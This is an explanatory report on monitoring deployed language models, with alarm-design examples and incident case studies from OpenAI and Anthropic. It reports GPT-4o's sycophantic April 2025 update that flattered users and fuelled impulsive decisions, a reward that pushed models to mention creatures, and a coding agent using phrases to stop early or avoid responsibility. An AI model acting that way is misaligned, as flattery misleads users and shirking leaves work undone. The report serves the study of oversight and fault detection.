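Average safety scores can also hide changes for particular types of content. OpenAI's report *GPT-5.3 Instant* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from 0.832 to 0.921, while the score for sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866. The average over five categories, which also included violent illicit behaviour, self-harm and biology, fell only slightly, from 0.929 to 0.922.

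When the score for one category falls, somebody still needs to read the cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a similar report, gives a score of 0.868 for hateful content, compared with 0.943 for an earlier version of the model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow these translations, but the grading had counted them as violations.

### Level, change or gap

An alarm can respond to a group's error rate itself, to its rise since the reference period, or to its distance from the rest of the traffic. The table shows what each would do in four invented cases, with a limit of 15% on the level and 5 points on the change and the gap:

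| Case | Group's error rate | Rest of the traffic | Level | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group gets worse | 8% → 20% | 8% → 8% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Everyone gets worse | 8% → 20% | 8% → 20% | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The group was always worse | 20% → 20% | 8% → 8% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Only the others improve | 12% → 12% | 12% → 6% | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

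Li's monitor detects changes, since it compares each topic with its own past average. A topic that was bad from the start gets a low baseline and triggers no alarm. A gap alarm would find such a topic, but it would also have gone off at the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, even though that move improved every language in the table.

The way a supplier reports its scores can determine, without anyone noticing, whether an audit tracks the gap between subgroups or the performance of each one. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives each model's score in other languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. These percentages show the gap, but they would stay the same if a new version scored 10% lower in every language, including English.

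For the shop, a daily alarm should probably track changes in the error rate, because a change points to a recent cause that a manager can undo, such as an update or a new batch of articles. The level of the error rate matters more when the shop decides whether to offer the assistant in a language. If the Polish error rate has always been 20%, it may be best to send these customers to an employee, but an alarm that tracks changes would never prompt that decision. The gap is most useful in a periodic audit with a set tolerance and enough grades from each group.

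If a judge model does the grading, the gap between two groups' error rates is less sensitive than either rate to a change of judge. When a new judge is equally stricter with everyone, both rates rise and the gap stays about the same. But if the judge changes only in Polish, the gap can move even when the model's answers haven't changed. Li's check on the judge could miss this, because it pools the pre-graded answers over all topics and so is less likely to detect a change in only one. A shop that relies on a judge for its Polish conversations should therefore keep a separate set of human-graded Polish answers and have each new judge score them.

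## Incident reports: which signals moved when deployed models got worse

An incident report starts from a known fault, so it can show which signals moved and which stayed flat. The cases below are a biased sample, though, because companies choose what to publish and seldom write about a fault that a monitor caught within an hour. The cases can therefore show how monitoring fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. The companies also published few of the scores they had, so any judgment here about which of the four statistics could have revealed a fault is inference.

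### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday. They edited the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

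The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the votes probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

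The offline tests before the launch generally looked good. In a live comparison, votes, preferences and usage patterns suggested that the small number of users who got the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

An alarm on falling approval would have missed this problem. Suppose 80% of votes are normally positive and the share rises to 85% because the model flatters people. With the simple bet from the first section and $\lambda = 0.5$, each vote multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by $1 + 0.5\,(0.80 - 0.85)$, or 0.975. After 100 votes the expected wealth is 8% of the stake, so the monitor would also take longer to detect a real fall in approval later. A two-sided alarm would have reacted to the rise, but somebody would still have had to treat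 higher approval as suspicious. Votes also stop being an independent check on the result once a company trains on them.

An error rate for conversations about personal advice would probably have been the best of the four statistics for detecting the problem, provided that graders counted excessive agreement as an error. A conformity score on the wording of replies would probably have changed on the first day, but it would also have changed after intended adjustments to tone, and OpenAI had made five major updates to personality and helpfulness in a year. A calibration score could have helped only where an answer was right or wrong, such as when the model confidently agreed with a user's false belief. Written corrections were the least promising signal because few users object to praise.

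OpenAI recognised the problem three days after the rollout began and published its early assessment of the cause five days after that. It doesn't say whether it recognised the problem that Sunday from votes, complaints or employees' own impressions.

### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

The next case took longer, although the model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a month of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that run it:

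| Fault | Start and main fix | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting gave high probability to tokens that should be rare | August 25 to September 2 | Some Sonnet 4 requests; Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token | August 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5 until September 4; Opus 3; probably some Sonnet 4 requests |

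Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance metrics did not detect the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that scores only the final result.

User reports did move. The Decoder describes developers widely sharing examples of bad answers by late August. Negative reports jumped on August 29, when a routine change in load balancing (the distribution of requests among servers) sent more traffic to the wrong machines. Anthropic didn't connect the two events at first because it had no clear way to match online reports with recent changes to its systems. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic calling the result "a confusing mix of reports". In *Model output quality* (2025),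 its public log of the incident, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the first two faults.

Error or correction rates by server type would probably have detected the routing fault best. In the first weeks, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, the overall error rate would have risen by less than a percentage point. The misrouted requests also clustered, because a follow-up message tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one misrouted request.

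Only the supplier could have made this comparison, because customers can't see which server answers them. Many customers also rarely encountered the fault. On Google Cloud it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a customer sending 10,000 requests a week would have encountered it at most about once every 25 weeks. On Amazon's service the share peaked at 0.18%, or 18 requests in 10,000.

The corrupted output was easier to detect. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and a program can count these answers without anyone grading them. Suppose one English reply in 10,000 normally contains foreign characters and the rate rises to one in 1,000. With one false alarm a year, the lower bound on CUSUM's delay is about 9,400 replies, or nearly a week for the furniture shop. For a service with a million replies a day, the bound is about 14,000 replies, or 20 minutes. Anthropic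 has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Token confidence might have missed this fault, because the misconfigured servers assigned high probabilities to the wrong tokens and the recorded probabilities would have looked normal. Detecting it would have required rescoring the text with a second, healthy model. The compiler fault instead removed the most probable token, so the model chose a less likely one. Confidence would then fall, if the log held the probabilities from before the removal. But this fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so rerunning the same prompt could produce normal output.

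### When engineers can't read the conversations

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that the rules limit how and when engineers can open conversations, especially those that no user has reported as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't look at many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

These limits matter more for diagnosis than for detection. A program can score each reply, store only the score with the server type and software version, and raise an alarm without anyone reading the reply. But somebody usually has to see examples to find out why the scores changed. Users knowingly share examples when they press a feedback button, though, as with votes, the people who use it may not be typical.

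Storing only numbers still leaves some privacy risk. Rao and colleagues cite research on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Broad totals protect individuals but can hide a fault in a small group, while timestamps and activity records can help identify a person even without a name. They also note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share with another company without consent. The shop could face this obstacle if it wanted its model supplier to investigate a bad week.

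### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained again, and once more there were three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the following dates:

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those on the default setting with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
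| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after more than an hour's pause, with the same two models |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic started to investigate in early March. At first it found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the faults. None of the changes affected the API, so a test that called the model directly would have found nothing wrong.

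Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, because in internal tests this made the agent much faster and only slightly less capable, and it announced the change in the product. Users soon said that the agent felt less intelligent. Most of them still kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so the acceptance rate would have made them look content. On April 14, a week after Anthropic reversed the change, Fortune (2026) reported the company's explanation that users had wanted the agent to use fewer tokens. Both complaints may have been genuine, since they could have come from different users, some running into their limits and others getting bad code.

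The deletion fault came from a change meant to save computation. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The fault passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

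Here an ordinary software metric, how often resumed sessions reused stored input, might have given the earliest warning. The repeated deletions prevented the system from reusing stored input from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. The reuse rate would probably have dropped within hours of the release. Among the four statistics, the pushback rate in resumed sessions looks most useful. If it rose from 45% to 55%, about 390 turns from each period would be enough to detect the rise, assuming independent turns. A large service collects that many quickly, but it can identify them only if its log records the length of the pause.

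The instruction about short replies limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It had passed weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If an agent solves 80% of tasks under one prompt and 77% under another, a simple comparison needs about 2,900 tasks for each prompt to detect the difference. Running the same tasks under both prompts lowers the number to about 780, if 6% of them go from solved to failed and 3% go the other way. In live traffic, differences between users and projects would add noise. A fixed test before the release was probably a better way to detect this change than any of the four statistics.

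Anthropic says users ultimately led it to the faults by sending reports through the agent's feedback command or posting examples that others could reproduce. Internal use is a weak signal when employees run a different version from customers, and Anthropic also plans to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code.

### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed public numbers on this incident came from outside the company. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits to Stella Laurenzo. Several signals moved together:

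| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |

Interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last days of March. The share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards.

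Part of the rise in interruptions comes from measuring them per tool call. Edits made up 7.1% of tool calls in the first period and 15.4% in the second, so the agent made about 14 calls per edit at first and 6.5 later. Interruptions per 1,000 edits rose from about 13 to 38, or about threefold, while the published rate rose more than sixfold.

The timing fits Anthropic's account only partly. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes. The user had also increased the number of agents running at once, from between one and three in February to ten or more in March, which could have led to harder tasks and less patience. The analysis attributes the decline to shallower reasoning, and estimates that the agent's reasoning had already become about 67% shorter by late February, before a change in early March hid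 it from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that this change affected only how the reasoning was displayed.

The analysis also used a script to detect phrases with which the agent tried to stop early or avoid responsibility. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. Some rise was almost inevitable, because the user had added each phrase in response to a specific incident, so the list was fitted to the bad period. A fair comparison would choose the phrases in advance or from a separate set of sessions.

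Despite these faults, the analysis shows that a customer can compute correction signals and simple measures of the agent's behaviour from local files. Anthropic could have tested the same measures across many customers, which would have reduced the influence of one group's projects. Correction signals still require a user who is present to correct the agent, and automated pipelines have no such user. A commenter quoted by InfoQ points out that a decline in these pipelines may stay hidden until several tasks later.

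### Codex and the goblins

A few extra log fields helped OpenAI investigate complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The complaints grew around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, while OpenAI's main product metrics and its employees' own use showed no immediate problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

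The team also modelled how many users came back each hour, using the software version, operating system, hardware and other fields. This compares subgroups by retention instead of error rate. This analysis and tests on each type of hardware pointed to slight problems on older machines, which OpenAI removed. The team also found a bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens, and later confirmed that it caused the mid-sentence language switches users had reported. The team estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

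OpenAI's investigation found no single large cause, and it was incomplete. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by johnzfitch, who traced and reported a fault in the program's start-up code on January 8, 2026, the fault had shipped 99 days earlier, on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that complaints about an overfamiliar tone led staff to count the model's verbal habits after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. A safety researcher asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin", and they found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. They did not find the increase especially alarming. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, they split the traffic by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of all other traffic.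 OpenAI then found that a reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

The word count is a crude conformity score, and splitting it by personality setting pointed to the cause. But the behavior had already spread during training to answers without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. An operator who had watched only the Nerdy group would have thought the problem was solved when OpenAI retired that personality in March.

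### What practitioners say about monitoring

These companies describe watching tests, votes, complaints, usage, retention and latency, but none mentions a calibration score. This is weak evidence of what they monitor, since they may compute scores they don't publish.

About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies attended the workshops that Rao and colleagues held in April and May 2025. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another complained that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes shared monitoring tools hard to build. A third said that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. The organisers sorted comments from their notes by theme, so the results show what practitioners find difficult but not what share of teams tracks a given statistic.

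One participant also observed that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This makes it more likely to catch faults that annoy many vocal users, such as programmers, than errors that people believe or never notice. Others said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Anthropic had that problem on August 29, 2025. Complaints jumped on the same day as the load-balancing change, but the main fix for the routing fault came six days later.
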